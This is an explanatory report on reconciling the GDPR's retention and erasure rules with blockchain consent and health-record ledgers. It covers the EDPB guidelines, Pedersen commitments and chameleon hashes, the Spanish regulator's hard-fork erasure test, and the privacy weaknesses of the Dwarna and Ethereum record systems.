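Nearly any medical ledger conflicts with the limits on how long personal data may be kept. Suppose a study ends in 2030 and the hospital has good reason to keep proof of consent until 2040. The ledger will keep recording other studies long after that. The EDPB does not accept the lifetime of the chain as a default retention period. If the purpose does not require the data to last as long as the chain, the controller may write the data to it only in a form that effectively prevents anyone from identifying the patient by means reasonably likely to be used. In 2040, the hospital must be able to delete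 the entry or make it anonymous.

The same limit applies to users' public keys and the transactions they signed, which is another reason for the hospitals to use institutional keys. The French authority was more lenient in 2018, when it accepted that such identifiers would last as long as the chain.

The EDPB accepts that deleting data from a chain may be impracticable. It therefore requires controllers to plan, early in the design phase, how they will make on-chain data anonymous when they receive a valid erasure request. The on-chain entry must not identify the patient directly, and the controller must erase any off-chain data that could reasonably be used to identify the patient indirectly. The remaining entry no longer means anything, but the nodes can still use it to check the chain. The Spanish authority has tested rewriting the chain itself as an alternative.

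A hospital that skipped this planning cannot defend itself by saying that erasure is now impossible, because under the guidelines "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The reasoning comes from Article 25, which already applied when the hospital, as controller, chose the technology that now prevents erasure.

The EDPB adds that if the designers did not provide for deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain". The four hospitals could do this, since they control every node and its backups, but it would also destroy the evidence of every other patient's consent, which the ledger was built to preserve.

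### Five ways to record a consent

The hospitals can record a consent on the blockchain in several forms. The more of the secret they keep off-chain, the more effect deleting it can have.

| Form of the on-chain entry | What stays on-chain | What the hospital must delete on request | What could later fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The consent itself | The entry, in every node's copy | A node may refuse to delete it or keep a copy |
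| Encrypted text | The unreadable text | Every copy of the decryption key, and the original | A key may survive, or somebody may break the cipher |
| Unkeyed hash | The hash | The entry, since deleting the original is not enough | An attacker can guess the input today |
| Keyed or salted hash | The hash | The original and its secret key or salt | A key may survive, or the hash function may prove weak |
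| Perfectly hiding commitment | The commitment | The original and its random number | A copy of the random number may survive |

Encryption protects the entry while the key is secret, and deleting the key makes the entry unreadable. The EDPB still treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will become outdated if the chain lasts indefinitely. The US government made the DES cipher a standard in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. A child's medical data may stay sensitive for 80 years. When a cipher fails, a hospital can re-encrypt its own database with a better cipher, but it can't recall the copies of a chain that others have already made.

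An unkeyed hash is worse, because an attacker can guess even patient numbers longer than the eight-digit ones discussed earlier. England's NHS number, for example, has ten digits, but the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine, so there are at most 10⁹ possible numbers. A good graphics card can calculate more than 10⁹ hashes a second, so an attacker can try them all in about one second. Storing the results takes about 32 gigabytes at 32 bytes per hash, and the attacker can then look up every patient on the chain without calculating any more hashes.

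Hashing more of the record adds only limited protection. If the hospital hashes the patient number together with one of four consent options and a date within the past ten years, the number of possibilities grows by a factor of 4 × 3,650, or 14,600, and trying them all takes about four hours. An attacker who already knows the patient's number needs at most 14,600 guesses.

A long random secret prevents such guessing. Cryptographers call it a salt if the hospital mixes it into the input, and a key if the hash function takes it separately. The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or key generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public chain. On a private chain, an employee at any of the four hospitals could run the same attack.

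The hospital needs a separate secret for each record. If it used one key for all its patients, deleting that key for one patient would leave it unable to verify everyone else's entries. Encryption has the same problem. In either case the hospital ends up with a second database of secrets, which it must protect and back up while still being able to delete any secret completely.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about keyed hashes. The EDPB lists them among the acceptable proofs of existence when it discusses storage methods. When it discusses erasure, it advises against storing personal data on a chain in plain text, encrypted or hashed form, and does not distinguish between keyed and unkeyed hashes. Using a cryptographic commitment instead of a keyed hash avoids this inconsistency.

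### How a Pedersen commitment works

A commitment lets the hospital fix a piece of data now and prove later what it was, without revealing it in the meantime. The EDPB singles out "perfectly hiding" commitments. Once the original data and the random number are gone, nobody can recover the data from the commitment or recognise them in it. The best-known scheme of this kind is by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, who published it in 1991:

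C = gᵐ × hʳ (mod p)

Here *m* is the data encoded as a number, *r* is a random number, and *g*, *h* and *p* are fixed public values. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The hospital writes *C* on the chain and keeps *m* and *r* in its own database. When an auditor wants proof, the hospital provides *m* and *r*, and the auditor checks that they produce the same *C*.

A small example uses *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 8. When the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every eleven steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1. So *m* and *r* only need to range from 0 to 10. To commit to *m* = 5 with *r* = 4, the hospital calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 2. Multiplying 9 by 2 gives *C* = 18.

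Now try *m* = 7 with *r* = 7. The first part is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13, and the second is 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 12. Their product is 156, which leaves 18 again. In fact, every possible *m* has exactly one *r* that leads to 18:

| *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The hospital picks *r* at random from eleven equally likely values, so the chance of getting 18 is one in eleven whatever *m* is. Someone who sees 18 on the chain therefore learns nothing about *m*, and a faster computer doesn't help. This makes the hiding perfect, whereas the protection from a hash depends on how many guesses an attacker can make.

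In the toy version, a dishonest hospital could fake the proof. After committing to 5, it could present the pair (7, 7) and claim that it had recorded 7. It can find this pair because it knows that 8 is 2³. Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent construction on elliptic curves, and choosing *h* so that nobody knows which power of *g* it is. Working out that power is infeasible for today's computers.

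A large quantum computer could do it, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Its owner could then forge proofs, but still could not discover which *m* the hospital originally chose. Encrypted entries are in more danger because the same algorithm would break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which many systems use to protect the keys of other ciphers. Anyone who had copied a chain protected this way could then read its entries, even years later. The EDPB wants controllers to consider quantum computers when they design the system and to review the risk periodically.

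Perfect hiding protects only the number *C*. If a forgotten backup still contains *r*, an attacker who finds it can test guesses for *m* just as with an unkeyed hash. The hospital must also choose a fresh *r* for every record, or two entries with the same content would look identical. The block still shows which hospital made an entry and when. If a clinic saw only one patient that afternoon, the time may be enough to identify the patient. The hospitals could reduce this risk by combining each day's commitments in a Merkle tree and writing only the root to the chain.

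When a patient makes a valid erasure request, the hospital has to find the right record and check whether it must keep proof that past research was lawful. If not, it deletes *m*, *r* and any note of where the entry is, including in backups and in copies it gave to others. Nobody can verify mathematically that staff have done this. Giannopoulou (2021), in *Putting Data Protection by Design on the Blockchain*, criticised blockchain projects for treating privacy as a matter of anonymity and unlinkability, and so neglecting people's rights and the accountability of those who run the system. A good test of the consent ledger would have staff process an erasure request from a fictitious patient, then have an outsider search the chain, the databases and the backups for anything that still connected the patient to the entry.

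### The objections and the EDPB's replies

The idea of deleting an entire chain drew the strongest protests. The trade association Blockchain for Europe, in its *BC4EU Response to EDPB Consultation on Guidelines 02/2025*, called deletion technically unfeasible on public networks, where thousands of computers hold copies, and disproportionate, because one person's request would harm every other user. Kerrigan, McClory and Marshall (2025), in *Response to EDPB Draft Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data*, added that deletion would destroy other people's property rights in assets recorded on the chain. Çağlayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani (2025), in *Misaligned Frameworks*, endorsed a comparison between deleting a chain and deleting the internet to enforce privacy, but acknowledged that immutability is conditional. In 2016, after an attacker exploited a smart contract known as The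 DAO, Ethereum's community agreed to reverse the effects.

The EDPB kept the sentence about deletion. In its July 2026 report on the consultation, it listed the view that immutability overrides the GDPR among the misinterpretations. This answers a legal claim that some respondents made but not the practical objection, because neither the report nor the guidelines explain how anyone would delete Bitcoin. For a hospital, the sentence about deletion is most useful as a warning against putting patient data on a public chain.

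Industry also wanted the EDPB to accept destroying an encryption key as erasure. Blockchain for Europe cited the Austrian data protection authority, which had held that making a person unidentifiable is enough, without physically deleting the data. The final guidelines allow a controller to answer an erasure request by anonymising the data, but the EDPB declined to recognise any particular cryptographic method as fully compliant.

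A second dispute concerned nodes. Blockchain for Europe argued that nodes carry out fixed rules without looking at the content, much like telephone companies, and that Ethereum's million or so validators could not answer requests from individuals. Kerrigan and colleagues found the proposed consortium unrealistic because the nodes on some networks compete and may join or leave anonymously. Çağlayan Aksoy and colleagues wrote that it is often impossible to know who runs a node or where it is. They cited estimates of about 83,000 Bitcoin nodes in January 2021 and 50,000 in 2022.

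The EDPB replied that it could not adopt readings of "controller" that contradict the GDPR's definition, or exempt a public chain because it is decentralised. Its legal argument is stronger, because the definition depends on who makes the decisions, regardless of how many people do so. The critics are right that a regulator could hardly enforce the definition against thousands of unknown operators, but this supports the EDPB's preference for permissioned chains. The critics also opposed that preference, which Kerrigan and colleagues considered a breach of technological neutrality and beyond a data protection regulator's remit. The EDPB answered briefly that permissioned chains make it easier to allocate responsibility.

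Blockchain for Europe and the EDPB both accept that wallet addresses, the identifiers derived from users' keys, can be personal data in some contexts. Blockchain for Europe did not want regulators to treat addresses, public keys and hashes as personal data by default. The EDPB refused to exclude them altogether, and added a footnote saying that they may be personal data when they make it possible to identify someone, directly or indirectly. Çağlayan Aksoy and colleagues pointed out that nobody has identified Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, although the whole chain is public. That example is of little help to a hospital, because the hospital would have its own list of which address belongs to which patient.

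The EDPB changed little after the consultation, mainly correcting terms and adding clarifications. It wrote that most critical comments were based on misunderstandings of the GDPR or fell outside its remit. It also turned down requests for detailed templates and architectural models, which would have helped hospitals.

### What is still unclear

The law firm Slaughter and May criticised the final version of the blockchain guidelines for leaving several questions open, including when encrypted or hashed data become anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people concerned. Yet the guidelines state without qualification that a salted or keyed hash of personal data is also personal data.

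The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on the same day, go further into this. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026). If a hospital sends an independent research institute records that do not identify patients by themselves, the draft assesses anonymity from the institute's point of view. If a company processes the data on the hospital's behalf, it uses the hospital's point of view. A cloud provider that runs a node for the four hospitals would therefore be handling personal data even if it saw only commitments.

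It is less clear how one hospital should treat another's entries, because it holds the commitments but not the random numbers. *Response to the EDPB Public Consultation on Guidelines 02/2025*, by Bilgesu Sumer, a researcher at KU Leuven, raised a similar problem with the 2025 draft. Sumer accepted that a commitment becomes useless once the original data are gone, but until then it serves to prove a link to those data, so it is still personal data for some of the parties. The draft on anonymisation also takes into account any help that an organisation could reasonably get from others, and the four hospitals work together closely. The cautious course is to treat every commitment as personal data until the hospital that made it has deleted the random number.

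Encrypted or hashed entries that count as anonymous may not stay anonymous. The EDPB tells organisations to take account of reasonably foreseeable technology, and the data become personal again if identification later becomes likely enough. A hospital could delete a decryption key in 2027 and treat the entry as anonymous, but if new technology can break the encryption by 2045, the hospital would be responsible for readable patient data on computers it does not control.

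Slaughter and May also noted that the guidelines lack concrete examples of public, permissionless chains that comply with the GDPR, and practical advice on correcting mistakes. The EDPB accepts that a controller can sometimes correct an entry by adding a later transaction that cancels it, but says that in other cases the right to rectification requires erasure. The guidelines do not say when a cancellation is enough. Suppose a clerk records a consent to an HIV study under the wrong patient's name. If the entry is in plain text, a cancellation leaves both the false statement and its correction on the chain for every member to read. If the entry is a commitment, the hospital can instead delete the random number used to create it and make a new entry for the right patient.

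## The Spanish regulator's test of erasure on an Ethereum chain

In November 2024 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Proof of concept Blockchain and the right to erasure*. It describes how AEPD staff removed one user's account address from a small Ethereum network that had no procedure for deletion, while keeping the network running. The test involved no health data, but the address represented a natural person, and a hospital that let patients sign ledger entries with their own keys would face the same task.

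### The network and the account

The staff built a private, permissioned chain on a single laptop. Two virtual machines each ran a validator, a node that may create blocks, and a third node ran directly on the laptop to simulate a node joining later. According to a technical annex, the AEPD's *Proof of Concept Blockchain and the right to suppression* (2024), they used geth, the official Ethereum software, in the last version that supported a consensus mechanism called clique. Clique is a form of proof of authority, in which only validators that the network has approved may create blocks. It relies on the validators' known identities instead of Bitcoin's puzzles or Ethereum's deposits.

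A script then generated ordinary activity among seven accounts, including transfers of Ether (worthless on this chain) and calls to two smart contracts that issued tokens. The account to be erased had sent and received Ether, received five tokens from the first contract, and created the second contract. It appeared in five of the chain's 19 transactions.

### Where the address was

An Ethereum node stores much more than blocks, so the AEPD had to look for the address in several other places.

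| Place | What pointed to the user | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions received | The address, as recipient or in data sent to a smart contract | Overwrote it with a row of 40 a's |
| Transactions sent | A signature from which anyone can calculate the sender's address | Overwrote one of the signature's three values |
| Balances | The account's entry in the list of balances | Replaced it with an empty entry |
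| Smart contract storage | The token balance and the creator's address | Overwrote both |
| Event logs | The address in the receipt for the token transfer | Overwrote it |
| Off-chain stores | Any linked database | Did not include one in the test |
| Working copies | Key files, caches and backups | Removed the key file, cleared the cache and left the rest to node operators |

The sent transactions are easy to miss because Ethereum does not store the sender's address in them. Software calculates it from the signature when needed. Overwriting one value of the signature changes the result to a different address, which almost certainly belongs to nobody.

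Smart contracts take the most preparation because where a contract stores an address depends on the order and type of the variables in its source code. The AEPD therefore had to know each contract's code. A hospital that bought a contract without its source code could not complete the search. Using the contract's own delete function would not be enough, because the old value would stay in the chain's history.

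### From the request to the hard fork

The staff removed the address with a hard fork, a software change that older versions cannot follow, so that every node must update or drop out. The procedure had five steps:

1. **Find the records.** A program searched a copy of the database for the account, overwrote the entries and saved the changed ones in a file.
2. **Build the update.** The staff added the changed entries to geth's source code, with instructions on when to apply them, and compiled a new version.
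3. **Install it.** They copied the new version to each node by hand and restarted the nodes.
4. **Signal agreement.** Each updated validator wrote a version number into a field of its new blocks that clique leaves unused. The idea comes from BIP-9, a procedure for agreeing on changes to Bitcoin.
5. **Fork.** Once four of the last five blocks contained the number, both validators overwrote the entries in their own databases. Later blocks recorded that the network had accepted the change, which tells any node that joins afterwards to do the same.

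The four-out-of-five threshold required both validators in this network to agree, because Clique makes them take turns and neither can create more than three of any five consecutive blocks. The test therefore shows what happens when every validator agrees, but not what the network would do if one hospital refused.

With a new block every 30 seconds, four blocks take about two minutes, but handling the request takes much longer. The AEPD proposes carrying out erasure requests in batches every month, or every three months where the GDPR allows an extension. A busy network would therefore need between four and twelve hard forks a year.

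Somebody also has to receive the requests, check them for fraud, decide whether another law requires keeping the data, and tell the person what happened. The AEPD lists twelve such roles. It left three to the nodes and gave the other nine to a central body, and one person filled all nine in the test. Hospitals should divide these nine roles among several people, because whoever builds the update could change any other record unnoticed. The AEPD suggests that each node could repeat the search and compare the results before installing the update.

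### What the checks established

After the fork, the staff rechecked the places they had changed. A block explorer, a program for browsing a chain, displayed 14 of the 19 transactions and gave errors for the other five. The account's Ether balance was zero, which is what geth returns for any account that does not exist. Its token balance was also zero, the second contract no longer named its creator, and the event log contained the row of a's.

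These checks show that the address had gone from the places the staff knew about, but not that the remaining data were anonymous. The AEPD reports no attempt to re-identify the user. The raw transactions still contain details such as amounts and times. Because the staff erased only one account, every string of a's belongs to the same person. Anyone who recognises one of the five transactions, perhaps a payment on a known afternoon, can attribute the others to that person. The other parties to those transactions also lose a record that ordinary tools can read.

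The method also leaves the altered blocks out of step with their hashes. The network continues only because nodes rely on their local databases instead of constantly rechecking earlier blocks. The AEPD calls this "inconsistency management". An auditor who recalculated every hash would find the mismatch and would need the erasure records to distinguish it from tampering. This is a serious drawback for hospitals that adopted a blockchain so that auditors could make that check.

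The program would also need work before it could run on a larger network. It found the account's balance by comparing only the first five characters of a hash, which allow about a million combinations. That is enough for seven accounts, but with 100,000 there is a 9% chance that another account shares the same five characters, and the program could then blank the wrong person's balance. The AEPD acknowledges this and says a simple extra check would prevent it.

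The authority describes the exercise as a laboratory test rather than a product. It also warns that repairing a system later does not excuse a controller who ignored data protection when designing it.

### Chameleon hashes

The main alternative keeps the hashes intact. *Redactable Blockchains* (Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs that use a chameleon hash. As with any secure hash, nobody can find a second input with the same result, unless they hold a secret number called the trapdoor. Whoever holds it can replace a block's content without changing its hash.

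One kind of chameleon hash uses the same formula as the Pedersen commitment. The small example with *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 8 contains a trapdoor because 8 is 2³. Suppose a block stores the entry *m* = 5 with the random number *r* = 4, which gives the hash 18. Since 8ʳ equals 2³ʳ, the hash depends only on the remainder when *m* + 3*r* is divided by 11. Here the sum is 17 and the remainder is 6.

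To delete the entry, the trapdoor holder sets *m* to 0 and *r* to 2, so that 3*r* leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The new hash is again 18, the remainder when 8² = 64 is divided by 23. The nodes replace (5, 4) with (0, 2), and the chain of later blocks still matches the hash.

This simple version is dangerous because a single deletion reveals the secret trapdoor to everyone who kept the old block. A hospital with that block now knows two pairs with the same hash. If the trapdoor is *x*, then 5 + 4*x* and 0 + 2*x* must leave the same remainder after division by 11, and 3 is the only number from 0 to 10 for which they do. Using larger numbers would not help. Calandra and colleagues call this the key-exposure problem and point to newer schemes that avoid it.

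### Who would hold the trapdoor

Calandra and colleagues describe three arrangements for holding the trapdoor. In the first, a single authority, such as a health regulator, holds it. Decisions are quick, but one theft or dishonest official is enough to compromise the ledger.

In the second, the members split the trapdoor so that several of them must cooperate to use it. The four hospitals with the consent ledger could require any three to act together. This takes more computing, and three hospitals could still conspire. Many of these schemes also leave no way to tell afterwards who took part.

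The third arrangement publishes the trapdoor and lets the nodes vote on each change. This leaves no secret to steal, but the protection depends entirely on the voting rule and the nodes that enforce it.

A thief with the complete trapdoor could turn a patient's refusal into a consent, or backdate it, and calculate a random number that keeps the hash the same. Other nodes would accept the altered block only if it met their rules for changes, but on a node the thief controlled, it would pass every hash check. In the earlier log shared by three hospitals, the hospitals could expose a forger by comparing their latest fingerprints. With a chameleon hash, the fingerprints would match, so the hospitals would have to compare the contents of the blocks.

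Honest deletions have the same problem. If one hospital's node is offline and misses a deletion, its latest hash matches the other nodes' even though it still holds the patient's data. A test of such a system should therefore search every node for the deleted entry rather than rely on matching hashes.

### Is an editable chain still worth having?

A blockchain that its members can rewrite may seem pointless. In *Blockchain technology for secure and efficient nephrology data management*, Evans, Özyilmaz and colleagues (2026) judged that rebuilding a chain takes too long to be practical in healthcare, and that a trapdoor places trust in a single party, which a blockchain is meant to avoid. They thought a well-built ledger database could be enough for an independent hospital. The EDPB accepts that changing a chain is technically possible but says it undermines consistency and protection against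 tampering. It recommends considering other tools where strong integrity is unnecessary.

The AEPD replies that immutability is a goal that participants agree to pursue, not a property of the technology, and that they can agree on exceptions. Ethereum has had around twenty hard forks in ten years, including the one that reversed the theft from The DAO. *La supuesta inmutabilidad del blockchain*, by two members of the authority's staff (Beltrán Pardo and Brazal Aragón, 2025), adds examples of 51% attacks, in which somebody who controls most of a network's computing power rewrites recent blocks. Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold have both been attacked this way.

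This evidence supports the claim that people govern blockchains, but it gives less support to the claim that they can erase data from them. Most of Ethereum's hard forks changed the rules for future blocks. The DAO fork moved the stolen Ether to a new contract but left the thief's transactions in the old blocks, where anyone can still read them. The 51% attacks replaced existing blocks, but only recent ones, and no hospital could use an attack on its own ledger as a deletion procedure. None of these cases is a precedent for removing one person's data from years of history, so the Spanish test is more original than the authority's argument suggests.

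An editable chain can still prevent one member from changing the record alone. This may be enough for the consent ledger, since the hospitals worried that one of them might quietly backdate a consent. The protection lasts only if several hospitals must approve each edit and the ledger records that an edit took place. Calandra and colleagues describe voting schemes that keep a hash of the original data so that outsiders can verify the change, but on a health ledger an attacker could guess a short entry from its hash. Recording only the date of the deletion and who approved it would be safer.

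As with any blockchain, though, an append-only database would be simpler if the hospitals could agree on who should run it. An editable chain therefore mainly suits groups of hospitals that cannot agree on an operator but trust each other enough to share the power to delete, and there are probably few such groups.

### Public chains and copies already taken

The Spanish method depends on a short list of known validators that install the update when asked. Public chains have no such list, and operators who refuse an update can continue the old chain. Some Ethereum users did this after the DAO fork, and their chain, Ethereum Classic, still exists. Personal data erased by a disputed fork would likewise remain on the chain that rejected it. The AEPD suggests that public networks could vote on erasures, but it did not test this. Ethereum's participants would also have to accept monthly or quarterly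 forks, whereas they have been used to one to three a year.

*By imposing a rigid interpretation of the GDPR*, an opinion piece from the French trade association Adan, warned that strict erasure duties could make many European blockchain projects inoperable. The Spanish test weakens this argument for small private networks, where the members can agree to delete data, but not for public chains.

Copies made before the fork are a problem on any chain, because a hard fork changes only the databases of the nodes that install it. Downloads, forgotten backups and disconnected nodes stay as they were. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and list what the network erased. The update makes this easier because it contains the altered entries.

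The AEPD had already dealt with uncontrolled copies of health data in a 2008 case, in which a Spanish medical centre had released a file of highly sensitive patient information through the file-sharing network eMule. It set up a team that used the file's hash to find people sharing it. The AEPD could order those within its jurisdiction to delete the file, but could only ask those abroad. It is easier to make members of a hospital blockchain delete their copies, because contracts can require them to do so and to accept audits. Auditors can search the backups a hospital declares, but they cannot prove that nobody made another copy.

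### Repetitions and later use

No one outside the authority appears to have published a repetition of the experiment. The AEPD promised "full reproducibility" in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), which it submitted for an international privacy award in June 2025. The form lists the technical note, the annex and a video. The annex names each geth file that the staff changed, but the form does not list the modified code, so another team would have to rewrite it. Calandra and colleagues found that editable blockchains in general have few real-world implementations.

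Alastria, a Spanish blockchain consortium with more than 400 member organisations, may offer the closest thing to a practical successor to the test. According to the AEPD, Alastria said it intended to build on the work. In May 2026 the consortium presented ISBE, a national network that it describes as having a "compliance-by-design architecture". LF Decentralized Trust's *Webinar with Alastria* reports that ISBE runs on Hyperledger Besu, an Ethereum program separate from geth, so Alastria could not simply install the AEPD's modifications. LF Decentralized Trust, which hosted the event, promised an explanation of "GDPR-compliant immutability" in its invitation, but it is unclear whether ISBE uses the AEPD's method to erase data.

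## Two health ledgers that keep patient data off the chain

Many designers of health ledgers keep medical data off the chain, hoping never to have to rewrite the chain. Their model is MedRec, which Asaph Azaria, Ariel Ekblaw and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2016. *Dwarna* (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) explains that MedRec keeps sensitive information in an ordinary database, where staff can delete it. Its Ethereum chain holds only hashes of the data and a log of which clinicians each patient has allowed to see the data. Clinicians who help run the chain receive aggregate data as a reward. Stamatellis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *A Privacy-Preserving Healthcare Framework Using Hyperledger Fabric*, objected that outsiders might link MedRec's transactions to individuals.

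Two later systems also keep medical records off-chain. Dwarna, from the University of Malta, records consent decisions on a permissioned chain. A 2025 design from Bangladesh puts pointers and access grants on public Ethereum. Their designers say the systems can be reconciled with the right to erasure, although both leave entries on the chain.

### Dwarna: a new pseudonym for every study

Dwarna (Maltese for "about us") is a web portal for the Malta Biobank, which stores samples such as DNA for research. It offers dynamic consent, meaning that donors decide study by study instead of signing one form for all future research, and can change their minds. Mamo and colleagues present it as a prototype.

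A donor visits the biobank, signs a consent form and gives a sample. The biobank assigns a pseudonym and keeps the link to the donor's real name in a physical register. The donor then logs in to the portal under the pseudonym and reads about current studies. For each study the donor joins, the software creates a new random identifier, and an ordinary database records which identifiers belong to which pseudonym.

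A consent entry on the chain contains the random identifier, a study number, "true" or "false", and the time. Suppose a donor joins two studies one evening and leaves the first in September:

| Identifier | Study | Consent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | 12 | True | 4 May, 20:14 |
| c91e | 15 | True | 4 May, 20:16 |
| 7f3a | 12 | False | 9 September, 08:02 |

Someone who learns that 7f3a is their neighbour cannot use that identifier to look up the neighbour's other studies, because the identifier for study 15 is different. This is an advantage over a single lasting pseudonym, but the recorded times weaken it. If the biobank receives ten unrelated consents spread evenly over a day, the chance that one falls within two minutes of the 20:14 entry is under 3%, so an observer could reasonably guess that 7f3a and c91e are the same person. Recording only the date would make this harder.

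Mamo and colleagues describe Dwarna's portal as storing donors' names, contact details and email addresses so that the biobank can reach donors and reset passwords. The software encrypts these details and decrypts them when needed, so an intruder who obtained both the database and the decryption keys could identify donors. Yet Mamo and colleagues also write that even someone with all of Dwarna's data could not find the donors' real identities, because the register is on paper.

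The chain also offers less protection against the biobank itself than one might expect from a blockchain. One server hosts the whole chain, so if the biobank rewrites it, no independent organisation has a copy to compare. Mamo and colleagues acknowledge that a private chain is more centralised and propose sharing it with other biobanks later. Until then, an ordinary append-only log with an outside auditor could serve the same purpose.

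### An Ethereum contract for every patient

Romel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management*, give each patient a separate smart contract on Ethereum. Patients decide who may read their records:

1. The patient's software encrypts a record with a new random key.
2. It uploads the encrypted file to a cloud service or to IPFS, a network of computers that share files, and receives a pointer to it.
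3. It writes the pointer, a hash of the encrypted file and a locked copy of the key to the patient's contract. Only the patient can unlock this copy.
4. To give a doctor access, the software locks another copy of the key so that only the doctor can open it. The patient signs a message containing this copy, the record number, the doctor's address, an expiry date and a random number that prevents anyone from using the signature twice.
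5. The doctor submits the message. The contract checks the signature and records the grant.
6. The doctor downloads the file, checks it against the hash, unlocks the key and decrypts the record.

In an emergency, two authorised physicians can jointly obtain access for two hours without the patient's signature.

The hash in step 3 is computed from a file encrypted with a 256-bit random key, so an attacker cannot find the contents by guessing, as they could with a hashed patient number.

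Revoking access is a bigger problem. When a patient revokes a grant, the contract marks it as revoked and stops giving the doctor the pointer. But Romel and colleagues note that the pointer is public in the contract's event log, and that only encryption keeps the records confidential. The doctor's locked key also stays readable on the chain. A doctor who never opened the record before the revocation could therefore still find the file, unlock the key and use it to read the record, unless the storage service refused the download.

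Romel and colleagues warn that revocation cannot take back a record the doctor has already decrypted, but they say it prevents future access. It does not if the storage network serves a file to anyone who has the pointer. To block access, the patient would have to encrypt the record again with a new key and have every copy of the old file deleted. Romel and colleagues offer re-encryption as an optional step for stronger protection, but a patient who presses "revoke" would probably expect it to happen automatically.

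### One erasure request in each system

If the Maltese donor asks the biobank to erase everything, the biobank destroys the sample and deletes the donor's entries in the database, the portal and the paper register. It must also find the backups and the files that hold the donor's credentials for signing chain entries, since the software saves these in more than one place. Mamo and colleagues say that data researchers have already processed usually stay in use, because removing them is often impossible and would hinder research.

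The three consent entries remain on the chain. Without the list of identifiers, nobody can look up who 7f3a was. The entries may be anonymous if the deletion was complete and nothing else identifies the donor, but they may not be if a researcher remembers that only one person left study 12 that September.

Erasing the link also removes the biobank's proof of consent. Article 7 of the GDPR requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, and the biobank can't do that with an entry that nobody can connect to a person. Before deleting the link, the biobank therefore has to decide whether it still needs the proof.

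If a patient makes the same request in the Ethereum system, Romel and colleagues propose deleting the off-chain files, blanking the pointers in the contract and keeping the permission and audit events as legally required logs.

The first part works only if nobody else has a copy. Since the pointers are public, anyone may have downloaded the encrypted files. A stranger can't read a copy today, but a doctor who once had access can still open it with the locked key in the chain's history. Destroying the patient's key would not prevent this. A large quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve encryption that locks the keys, which would expose the copied records to everybody.

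Blanking the pointers changes only the contract's current contents. The event log still contains the original pointers and hashes, just as the event log in the Spanish test still contained the user's address until the staff overwrote it. The contract accepts this change only from the patient's address, so a hospital cannot make it for a patient who has lost the private key.

| | Dwarna | Ethereum record system |
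|---|---|---|
| What the operator can delete | Sample, account, register entry and list of identifiers | Encrypted files under its control |
| What stays on-chain | Random identifiers, study numbers, consent decisions and times | Patient's and doctors' addresses, grants, times, old pointers, hashes and locked keys |
| Who can read it | Participants with permission | Anyone |
| What could reconnect it to the person | A surviving backup, or an unusual combination of study and time | Anyone who knows the patient's address, or a former recipient with a saved file |

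Dwarna's method is much closer to what the EDPB accepts, because deleting off-chain data can remove the link to the person. On Ethereum, that link is the patient's own address, which no hospital can delete.

### What an access grant reveals

An observer can learn a lot from the Ethereum contract without decrypting any record. Romel and colleagues acknowledge that the chain shows which addresses share health data, how many records each patient has, when patients create them and who has permission to read them.

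| Date | Public information | Possible inference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A new record; the encrypted file is 10 MB | The patient had a scan |
| 5 March | One-year access for an oncologist | A doctor suspects cancer |
| 28 March | Access for a fertility clinic | The planned treatment may affect fertility |
| 14 June | Two-hour emergency access for two physicians | The patient became seriously ill |

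The file size can hint at the type of record because this kind of encryption does not hide the record's length. In Romel and colleagues' test data, simple observations took about 1 KB and imaging reports up to 10 MB. Padding every file to one of a few standard sizes would hide most of this difference.

A grant to an oncologist is strong evidence, though not proof, that the patient has cancer. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 have cancer. If 90 of them give an oncologist access, and so do 99 patients without cancer because of harmless lumps and false alarms, then 90 of the 189 grants come from people with cancer. An observer who sees such a grant can raise the estimated chance that the patient has cancer from 1% to 48%. If 80 of the 90 also give a radiotherapy clinic access, and only one of the 99 does, the estimate for a patient with both grants rises to 99%.

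The observer also has to know who owns these addresses. Every patient of the oncologist learns the oncologist's address, and could search the public event logs for everyone else who has granted that address access. Each doctor who has received a grant knows the patient's address, and an exchange that sold the patient Ether for the fees may know it too. Because one contract holds all of a patient's grants, identifying the patient once exposes the whole history of grants. Dwarna avoids this by using separate identifiers.

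Romel and colleagues suggest that doctors use a new address for each patient. This would stop the simple search, but the doctor pays the fee for recording the grant, so each new address would need money. If a hospital sent that money from one account, it would link the addresses again.

Another of their proposals might help more, although they designed it so that large hospitals wouldn't need a separate grant for each clinician. The patient gives access to the hospital as a whole, and the hospital decides which staff may decrypt the record. A grant to a general hospital reveals much less than a grant to an oncologist, though a grant to a specialist cancer hospital would still reveal the diagnosis. Patients would have to trust the hospital's internal access rules, as they already do with ordinary records.

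According to Romel and colleagues, complete metadata privacy contradicts auditability. That is true if anyone must be able to audit the full log. A hospital could instead show the full log to the patient and an appointed auditor, and publish only the root of a Merkle tree to prove that nobody has changed the log.

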